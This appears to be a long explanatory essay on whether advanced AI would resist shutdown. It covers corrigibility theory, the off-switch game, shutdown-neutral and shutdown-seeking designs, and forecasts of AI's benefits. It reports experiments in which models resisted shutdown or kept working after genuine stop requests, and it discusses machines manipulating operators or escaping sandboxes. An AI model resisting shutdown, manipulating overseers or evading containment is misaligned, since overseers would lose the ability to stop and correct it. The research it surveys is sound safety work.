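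Thorstad is right that nobody should use n/(n + 1) as the probability that a real machine will resist. But the agent in CoinRun also generalised from its experience to the wrong goal, and a superintelligence could do something similar. During its training, people would probably have been able to enforce every shutdown, so "stop when people ask" and "stop when people can make you" would have fitted its experience equally well. The two rules would lead to different behaviour only once the machine was powerful enough to refuse.

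### When a request to stop is evidence of danger

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics of these theorems. He argues that people who fear catastrophe have to show that a machine would resist a shutdown even when it was about to cause a catastrophe and people had asked it to stop, not just that machines would sometimes resist.

Staying on helps with almost any single goal, but a machine may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one of them. A catastrophe would also interfere with many other goals, since a machine that wants to run a good hospital needs living patients. Thorstad compares a machine that respects people's wishes to his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but, once told to drop them, would rather do so than disobey. Thornley's First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. After such a request, an agent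 that respected people's wishes would care whether it interfered with the button, so it would no longer meet the theorem's third condition.

A request to stop is also evidence. People seldom halt a useful machine for no reason, so a request should make the machine think it more likely that carrying on would do serious harm. Suppose that someone has asked the machine in the numerical example to stop and is about to press the button. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0. Blocking it would be worth 0.95 if nothing were wrong. But let *q* be the probability that carrying on would cause a disaster, which the machine counts as −10. Blocking is then worth

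(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) − 0.05 = 0.95 − 11q

This is negative when *q* is above about 0.086. If the request raised the machine's estimate of the chance of disaster to one in ten, it would let people switch it off. If it valued a disaster at −100, a chance of 1 per cent would be enough.

A machine that thought ahead could reach the same conclusion before anyone had asked. In the original example, somebody presses the button with probability 0.2. Let *q* now be the chance that such a press would prevent a disaster, and assume that people would spot any disaster coming. Blocking the button is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 11q) − 0.05, or 0.95 − 2.2q. Leaving it alone is still worth 0.8, so the machine would have a reason to keep the button working once *q* is above about 0.07.

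Anyone defending the motive premise against this objection must assume that the machine would not count the disaster as bad or would not believe the warning. A machine that cared only about its task would assign the harm to people a value of 0 instead of −10, so nothing people told it about that harm would change its choice. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build it.

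The assumption that the machine would not believe the warning is more plausible the more intelligent the machine is. A request is evidence only if the people making it might know something the machine does not. A formal model called the off-switch game makes this point precise. A superintelligence might have checked its plan far more thoroughly than its operators could and reasonably conclude that they were mistaken. Its *q* would then stay close to zero after the request. If its makers had given it a slightly wrong idea of what counts as harm, it would be just as confident but wrong.

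Thorstad thinks a machine that does not always do what people want is still far from one that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He notes that his dog does not always do what he wants either, but it "will not eat me". The comparison favors machines, since people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years and have no such experience with superintelligence. Still, Thorstad has shown that the motive premise does not follow from great intelligence and a goal alone. It also requires that the machine's makers failed to give it enough concern for people, or enough doubt about its own judgment.

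### What current models do

Experiments on today's AI models give some idea of how often developers fail in this way. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad knows of, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

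Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instructions said to comply even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when they put shutdown above everything else.

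Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of test and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the researchers stated that complying with a shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that it also vanished in three leading models when the researchers told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model trying to save itself should have resisted more strongly after learning this.

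The explanation supports LeCun's claim that machines have no instinct for survival, but it also fits Omohundro's argument that they could resist shutdown without one. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist in order to finish its work. However, most of the models complied once people made their wishes clear, which supports Thorstad's point that a machine can have more than one goal. He adds that the study used a single task, that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, and that only one of the thirteen was hard to correct.

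Later models comply more often, at least when they can tell who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, each of which could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests in each of the three sets.

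The researchers also tested the models when they had no way to check a request. In other tests, the researchers hid a fake request in the data a model was reading. The table gives the results for the benchmark with the most resistance.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
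| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance in these tests is sensible caution, because an agent that anyone could stop with a forged message would be of little use to a hospital or a bank. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it could not check, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost everyone, including impostors.

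In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so caution does not explain all of them. Some models wrote that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. One request to stop at once included a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its computing budget. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On one of the benchmarks, the models gave no reason for about half of the failures.

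Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The judges gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of 0.95 or more out of 1. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use, so the low rates in those sessions are harder to attribute to models recognising a test.

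These tests began when the models were asked to stop, but a superintelligence might already have acted by then. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing tasks that people had just given them, so the study did not test how they would respond if they had picked up a goal of their own in training, as the agent in CoinRun did.

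## Designing a machine that accepts being switched off

If developers could build a superintelligence with no reason to defeat its fail-safes, its ability to defeat them would matter much less. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this aim its usual name. They call a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". As Thorstad lists their conditions, a corrigible system:

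- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

Accepting being switched off involves more than stopping when someone presses the button. A machine that always obeyed the button could still let the button's wiring corrode, or build a successor without a button.

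### Paying the machine to obey

An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses its off button. Suppose finishing its task is worth 1 to the machine and the reward for shutting down is *b*. If *b* is 0.5, the machine gains more by finishing, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If *b* is 2, it gains more by being shut down, so it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its operators. *b* must be exactly 1 for the machine to have no reason to interfere, which fits Thornley's theorem about agents that care whether they are on or off.

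That balance is hard to maintain. If the machine discovers a better way to do its task, worth 1.2, a reward of 1 becomes too small. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. In its example, a guard has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against people. A very intelligent AI would try to control the guard, the detonator or the explosives. But if its makers continually adjusted its compensation so that it always expected to do equally well with or without an explosion, it would gain nothing by controlling any of these.

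Indifference still falls short of corrigibility. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, requires the machine to want to keep the switch working even when it can rewrite its own code. An indifferent machine expects the same value whether or not the switch works, so it will leave a broken switch alone if repairing it would lower that value by even 0.01. It would also take the switch's wiring if using it for something else raised the value by 0.01. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the paper's four authors worked, acknowledged that no proposal had yet met all the requirements.

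### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a way to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. The machine in their model aims only to do what is best for a particular person. It is unsure what that is, and it treats the person's decisions as evidence.

The machine has a plan and three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person either allows it or switches the machine off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose the machine thinks the plan is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the options that involve the plan are worth:

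Acting at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Deferring to the person: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deferring is better because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. The machine doesn't need a special reward for obeying, so nobody has to keep that reward in balance.

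The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the plan's merits. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the machine off regardless of those merits, waiting would be worth only 0.1, compared with 0.2 for acting at once, so the machine would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person misjudges the plan, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

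0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

This is more than 0.2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the machine will defer even to a rather poor judge. But suppose it has studied the matter and is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. Acting is now worth 0.98 and deferring 0.99 − e, so it defers only if *e* is below 0.01. In general, a machine that gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, where *p* is at least one half, defers only if

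e < 1 − p

A machine has reason to defer to a person only if that person is less likely to misjudge its plan than the plan is to be bad. A better-informed machine therefore has less reason to defer. If a superintelligence were 99.99 per cent sure of its plan, it would defer only to someone who erred less than once in 10,000 times, and few people could judge a complicated plan that reliably. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine with no uncertainty at all will not defer to a fallible person.

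People would sometimes want a machine to behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If a machine's 99 per cent confidence is justified, overruling a person who errs 2 per cent of the time produces better results on average. The danger is that its confidence might not be justified, and it would then overrule people when they were right.

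Developers cannot solve this just by making the machine doubt itself more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a machine too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be very useful.

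The original paper modelled human error more optimistically than the simple *e* does. If a plan is worth *U* to the person, the chance that the person allows it is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/k))

where *k* measures how error-prone the person is. With k = 1, a plan that would do harm of 1 gets through 27 per cent of the time, but a plan that would do harm of 5 gets through less than 1 per cent of the time. People in this model make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That seems reasonable for choosing a restaurant. But a superintelligence's plan to stabilise the climate could have enormous stakes and be harder to check than anything people had judged before.

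The model also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only by watching whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had other sources of information, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### Why deference is not guaranteed

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a machine built this way might still not defer. The first is that it might not value learning about people's preferences. The proof assumes that the machine maximises its average result and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case can have a reason to avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. A machine that suspects it might update its beliefs wrongly can also have a reason to refuse information, even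 when getting it takes no effort. Perfect updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should have some doubt that it updates correctly. The caution that people might want in a powerful machine could therefore weaken its reason to consult them.

Neth's other reason is that people give misleading answers. They misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she will want the hotel and its average value to her would then be 45. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

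40.5 − 41ε

Rob does better to book the hotel without asking Alice once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob could also ask her and then book it whatever she says.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to avoid having to write down exactly what people value. Neth replies that developers would instead have to give the machine the right starting beliefs about what people value, which is probably just as difficult. A machine with the wrong beliefs might be confident enough to carry out a plan to stop climate change without asking, even if the plan permanently turned the sky orange. Neth takes this example from Russell.

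Neth has shown that the off-switch game doesn't guarantee that a machine will defer, but how often it would fail to do so is less clear. He thinks the probability is substantial because misleading signals are so common, but little is at stake in the hotel example. Suppose that a plan has a 99 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −50. If the person errs with probability e, acting is worth 0.49 and deferring is worth 0.99 − 1.49e, so the machine will defer unless the person errs more than about a third of the time. A machine that took the possibility of disaster seriously would therefore defer even to quite unreliable people. But if it put the chance of disaster at one in a million, it would defer only to someone who erred less than about once in 20,000 times. Deference therefore depends heavily on whether the machine remains suitably unsure of itself as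 it becomes more capable.

### Machines that do not mind how long they run

Thornley has proposed a design that is meant to work even if the machine's beliefs and goals are badly wrong. The machine would have preferences between two lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. For example, it would rather collect four coins in an hour than two, but would have no preference between four coins in an hour and ten in a day. If it rated those last two options as equally good, any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. The design avoids this difficulty with indifference because the machine does not rank the two options at all.

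A machine like this should not give up any of its score to change how long it runs. Suppose it has an even chance of a short run, in which it would score 10, or a long one, in which it would score 40. By giving up 2 points, it could raise the chance of a long run to 90 per cent. An ordinary machine would do so, because its expected score would rise from 25 to 35. The neutral machine compares scores separately for each run length. It would score 8 instead of 10 in a short run and 38 instead of 40 in a long one, so it would not give up the points.

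In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train agents to be neutral in this way. Their simplest agents moved around a *gridworld*, a small board of squares with walls and coins of different values. Each game ended after a fixed number of steps unless the agent entered a square containing a button that delayed the end. In one example, the game lasted two steps, or three if the agent pressed the button. The agent could collect at most a coin worth 2 in the short game or one worth 4 in the long game.

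An agent given an ordinary reward, based only on the coins, learns to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues had each agent play the same board 32 times and reduced the reward for choosing a length it had already chosen often. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that had picked the short game three times and the long game once would earn 0.64 (0.8²) times as much for another short game as for an equally well-played long one. They also scored the coins as a share of the maximum available in a game of that length. The agent earned the most by varying the length unpredictably and playing each game as well as possible.

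They measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices between lengths. If P(l) is the chance that the agent chooses length *l*, the score is

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. On boards they had not seen in training, agents given the ordinary reward scored 0.00, and agents given the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. A score of 0.75 means a split of roughly 79 to 21. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 74 per cent compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suspect that varied play stopped the agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training boards.

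A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a harder test with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, each model only chose between runs of different lengths. In the test, it could give up some of its score to make a longer run more likely, as in the example with 10 and 40 points. Training reduced the average probability that it would do so from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Giving up score in this way was the models' most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards.

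The models had learned something more general than the choices they practised, which matters because nobody could train a superintelligence on every way it might avoid being switched off. But they had not learned it perfectly. Llama became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training cut the rate at which it chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent, which would still be alarming in a powerful machine. According to the project's own account, the work has so far covered only simple agents and settings.

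It also acknowledges that nothing in the design prevents a neutral machine from creating machines that are not neutral, but it gives two reasons to worry less about this. The easiest way for the machine to make another agent would be to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. The machine also would not sacrifice anything to hide its actions in order to run longer, so people would probably notice in time to intervene.

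Thornley prefers this approach mainly because a trainer can see how long an agent ran far more easily than whether it cares about people. The reward is therefore less likely to teach the agent something unintended. Nobody has yet compared how well neutrality and good values hold up in unfamiliar situations.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality carries a high *safety tax*: the machine gives up a lot of performance to become safer. He describes a board on which the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins on the board. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half of the time. If the short game yields one coin and the long game two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half of the time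 and would average 50.5.

The agents' high usefulness scores do not reflect this loss, because the measure compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he has not paid his taxes. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores that it could choose the better length.

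The loss could be even larger with more lengths to choose from. If an agent chose evenly between ten lengths and only the longest was worth anything, it would get, on average, a tenth of the available value.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent that got the most coins overall would have to prefer longer games, and so might resist being switched off. Thornley argues that neutral agents could still be useful in practice, because they would act like agents that treated the probability of running for any given length of time as fixed and did their best for each length. The team has yet to test this.

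How much the tax matters depends on who decides how long the machine runs. If people decide, they can leave a useful machine on, and they lose little if it makes no effort to stay on. They would lose more with a machine that had to look after itself, such as a probe on another planet that must keep its batteries warm to survive the night. A superintelligence in a data centre would be more like the first case, so Thorstad's coin example probably overstates what people would lose. His broader objection is that the tax is worth accepting only if machines would otherwise be likely to resist in dangerous situations, which he doubts. A company might also reject the tax for a worse reason, to keep up with rivals that had not accepted it.

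### Machines whose goal is to be switched off

Some researchers would give a machine the goal of being switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early design by Martin and colleagues in which being shut down had a reward of zero and every other state had a negative reward. The agent therefore shut down as soon as it could. It was safe, but it would do no work if it could reach the switch.

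Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving the machine the goal of being shut down. People would keep the shutdown button out of its reach and press it once the machine had done a useful task. If the machine became able to escape their control, it would use that ability to reach the button and shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. A machine might hide such abilities from a monitor, but this one would be trying to set off the tripwire.

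In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the design further. He would place the machine inside two sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, one within the other. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible, but the inner one would be deliberately weak, so that a machine with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. For example, if people feared that the machine might gain unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public web page that shut it down as soon as it visited. If they feared that it might manipulate people, they could provide puzzles about human psychology that were easier to solve than manipulating a real person, and have the correct answers unlock the button. A machine that could do none of these things would pursue its second goal, helping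 people.

Under this design, the capability premise works in people's favor, since a machine better at defeating containment would stop sooner. But Conitzer lists many ways it could go wrong. A machine determined to be off might blow up the world to achieve that. It might first build other powerful machines to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it made large changes to improve its chances. It could also spend so much time trying to escape that it did little useful work. Or it might fail to reach the button for years, then succeed after people had come to depend on it.

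Soares and colleagues had also raised the concern that the machine might manipulate people into switching it off, by threatening them or causing just enough damage to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, because the machine would have little reason to do harm if it had an easier way to reach the button. The danger is therefore greatest when a machine is strong enough to hurt people but cannot get out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer's design is meant to prevent that combination, but it works only if its builders have thought of every dangerous ability.

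Conitzer also works out what would have to be true for the method to be certain to work:

1. Below every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. People test a machine between these two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That machine leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button at once.
4. People then stop building stronger machines.

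If all four held, nobody would build a dangerous machine, because a weaker one would already have switched itself off and people would have heeded the warning. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers them mainly to show how hard a foolproof design would be. A sudden jump in ability would violate the second. The third assumes that training can reliably give a machine the goal its makers intended, which is the problem all these designs are meant to help with. The fourth depends on people, who might strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the machine back on. A company that had spent billions on a model would be under great pressure to do that.

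Conitzer recommends the method only as an addition to others. It would conflict with Thornley's, because a machine cannot both prefer to be switched off and have no preference about how long it runs.

### Machines that care about people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CNN in September 2026 that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The US Senate was arguing over a kill-switch bill at the time. Hinton would instead make AI care about people. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in a talk at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he compared a more capable AI to a parent looking after a dependent child. "So we should make them so they really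 care about us," he told *The Telegraph* there, adding that otherwise "we're toast".

Hinton's proposal gives up much of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible machine, since even a kind machine might refuse to be switched off. People would then depend entirely on how well it cared for them. If it protected their health but disregarded their freedom, for example, they could not correct it.

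Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last once it could change its own code. Bostrom's account of instrumental goals offers some reassurance, since it implies that a machine that truly cared about people would have a reason to preserve that concern when it rewrote itself. The machine could still lose that concern by mistake while changing something else. If training had given it a slightly distorted kind of care, it would also have the same reason to preserve the distortion.

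## What good superintelligence could do

A machine that cared about people and was far more capable than they are could do enormous good. The fifth step of the argument for fear is that such benefits do not outweigh the danger, so the argument depends partly on how large they are likely to be and how soon they could arrive.

### Why more intelligence might speed up research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most detailed hopeful case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined an AI more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials and direct laboratory robots. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people.

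How much a superintelligence could achieve depends on what is holding research back. Amodei points out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so he doubts that even a superintelligence would do drastically better.

He thinks biology has more to gain. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and it is often a new way of measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A researcher who had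 read everything might have made the connection much sooner.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much difference waiting makes. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

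1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Even with AI that works 50 times as fast, a project can finish in a tenth of the time only if waiting originally took up less than about 8 per cent of it, and few medical projects involve so little waiting. Amodei answers that many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on them all at once. A field could then produce ten times as many results a year even if each took nearly as long as before. But the first results would still arrive late, which matters a great deal to people who are already ill.

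### The predictions and their dates

The table gives Amodei's main predictions for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He calls them guesses and expects many of the details to be wrong.

| Area | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95 per cent or more |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
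| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years |
| The poorest countries | About half of the health benefits reach them |

Amodei's cancer figure goes further than his reasoning supports. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a hundred. A fall of 95 per cent would take about 148 years, so even a century of progress compressed into a decade would not be enough unless that rate also improved.

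Amodei also bases his lifespan forecast on a past trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, and he argues that a compressed twenty-first century could double it again. But much of the earlier rise came from saving children, as he acknowledges, and that gain can't be repeated. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing. No one could confirm within ten years that a treatment had worked, because a 75-year-old would need another 75 years to reach 150. Researchers would need biological signs of ageing that reliably predict how long people will live, and Amodei thinks finding them might be the most important step.

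The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) quotes his estimate that medicine currently adds about four months a year, so it would have to extend lives about three times as fast to reach that point.

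In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an extract from his latest book, Kurzweil expected the most diligent and best-informed people to reach longevity escape velocity around 2030. He also expected tiny medical robots in the blood to help people largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. According to Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, by July 2026 his estimate for escape velocity was around 2032, still six years away. Gefen found scientists intrigued but far from convinced, and most of the relevant work was still in cells, animals or early human studies.

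In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI systems that could produce new insights in 2026, robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. With that abundance and good governance, he wrote, people could "theoretically have anything else". He also thought robots might eventually run the whole supply chain that builds more robots. His prediction for 2026 has come true in mathematics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November 2026, saying that AI could eventually make death a choice.

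Amodei has kept his timeline but become less cautious about what AI will achieve. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that if powerful AI came early, all this might happen within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In a video for investors in November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In the essay, he had predicted only better treatment for heart disease and said that some rare cancers might persist. He made the stronger claim when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to give the essay more weight.

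Amodei was less confident about poverty than about disease. His "dream scenario" for the developing world was growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He said this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the $2,000 he gives for the region would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so the region would need the full decade to approach China's roughly $13,000. Population growth would delay it further. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. In January 2026 Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* reported that Amodei expected AI to raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 per cent.

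### What AI had achieved by the end of 2026

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given number of points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

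In another result, Anthropic's Fable helped mathematicians disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point in space according to polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule passes a certain test, which shows that it can be undone near every point, then a single set of polynomial formulas can undo it everywhere. Fable found a rule that passes the test but has no such inverse. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a blind search.

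These results show that AI can make discoveries that excellent researchers had failed to make for decades. They also weaken the claim that current AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check a proof in minutes and a system can learn from an enormous number of attempts. In Luuk's simulations, slow tests limited even a perfect searcher's progress.

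*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with help from AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

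The trial enrolled its first women in 2021, and these results came out in January 2026. Researchers spent much of that time waiting to see which women would develop cancer before their next screening, and better software could not have shortened the wait. The AI found cancers earlier but did not treat them.

New drugs take even longer. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. To eliminate cancer before the end of 2036, the necessary drugs would have to enter that process by about 2029 at the present pace. TechSpot reports that this is why medical experts saw no chance of a complete cure within ten years.

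Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The size of a trial depends on how large an effect it has to detect. For a common type of trial comparing two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

16 / d²

where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. When *d* is 0.1, each group needs about 1,600 people. When *d* is 0.5, 64 are enough. A very effective drug can therefore get through smaller and cheaper trials, and regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. Amodei wants them to prepare for AI by deciding now which tests they would let simulations replace. Without reform, he expects a flood of new drugs to overload the system.

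This is a good answer for diseases that progress quickly, but it is less convincing for Alzheimer's, because a trial of even a perfect preventive drug can't show that it works until untreated patients become ill. Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulated patients will provide some of the evidence in hours. But researchers would first have to check the simulations against real patients, and a simulation is most likely to be wrong about a drug that works in an entirely new way.

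*I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* is by a woman with a mutation that gives its carriers a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, so she has more reason than most to hope that Amodei is right. She still does not believe AI is likely to cure cancer soon, and reports that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

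### Problems that may not yield to intelligence

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) objects to the hopeful view for a different reason. Altman wrote of "fixing the climate", and Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that hunger and poverty would be solved. The paper replies that such problems persist partly because solving them requires many people, companies and governments to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone and in place before it was too late. A superintelligence might find such a solution, but one may not exist.

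A simple example shows why cleverness may not help. Suppose that 100 identical countries could each cut their emissions at a cost of 10, and that each country's cut would bring benefits of 100, shared equally among all of them. Every cut is worth making for the world as a whole. But a country that makes one pays 10 and gets back only 1, so if each looks after itself, none acts, even if they all understand the problem perfectly.

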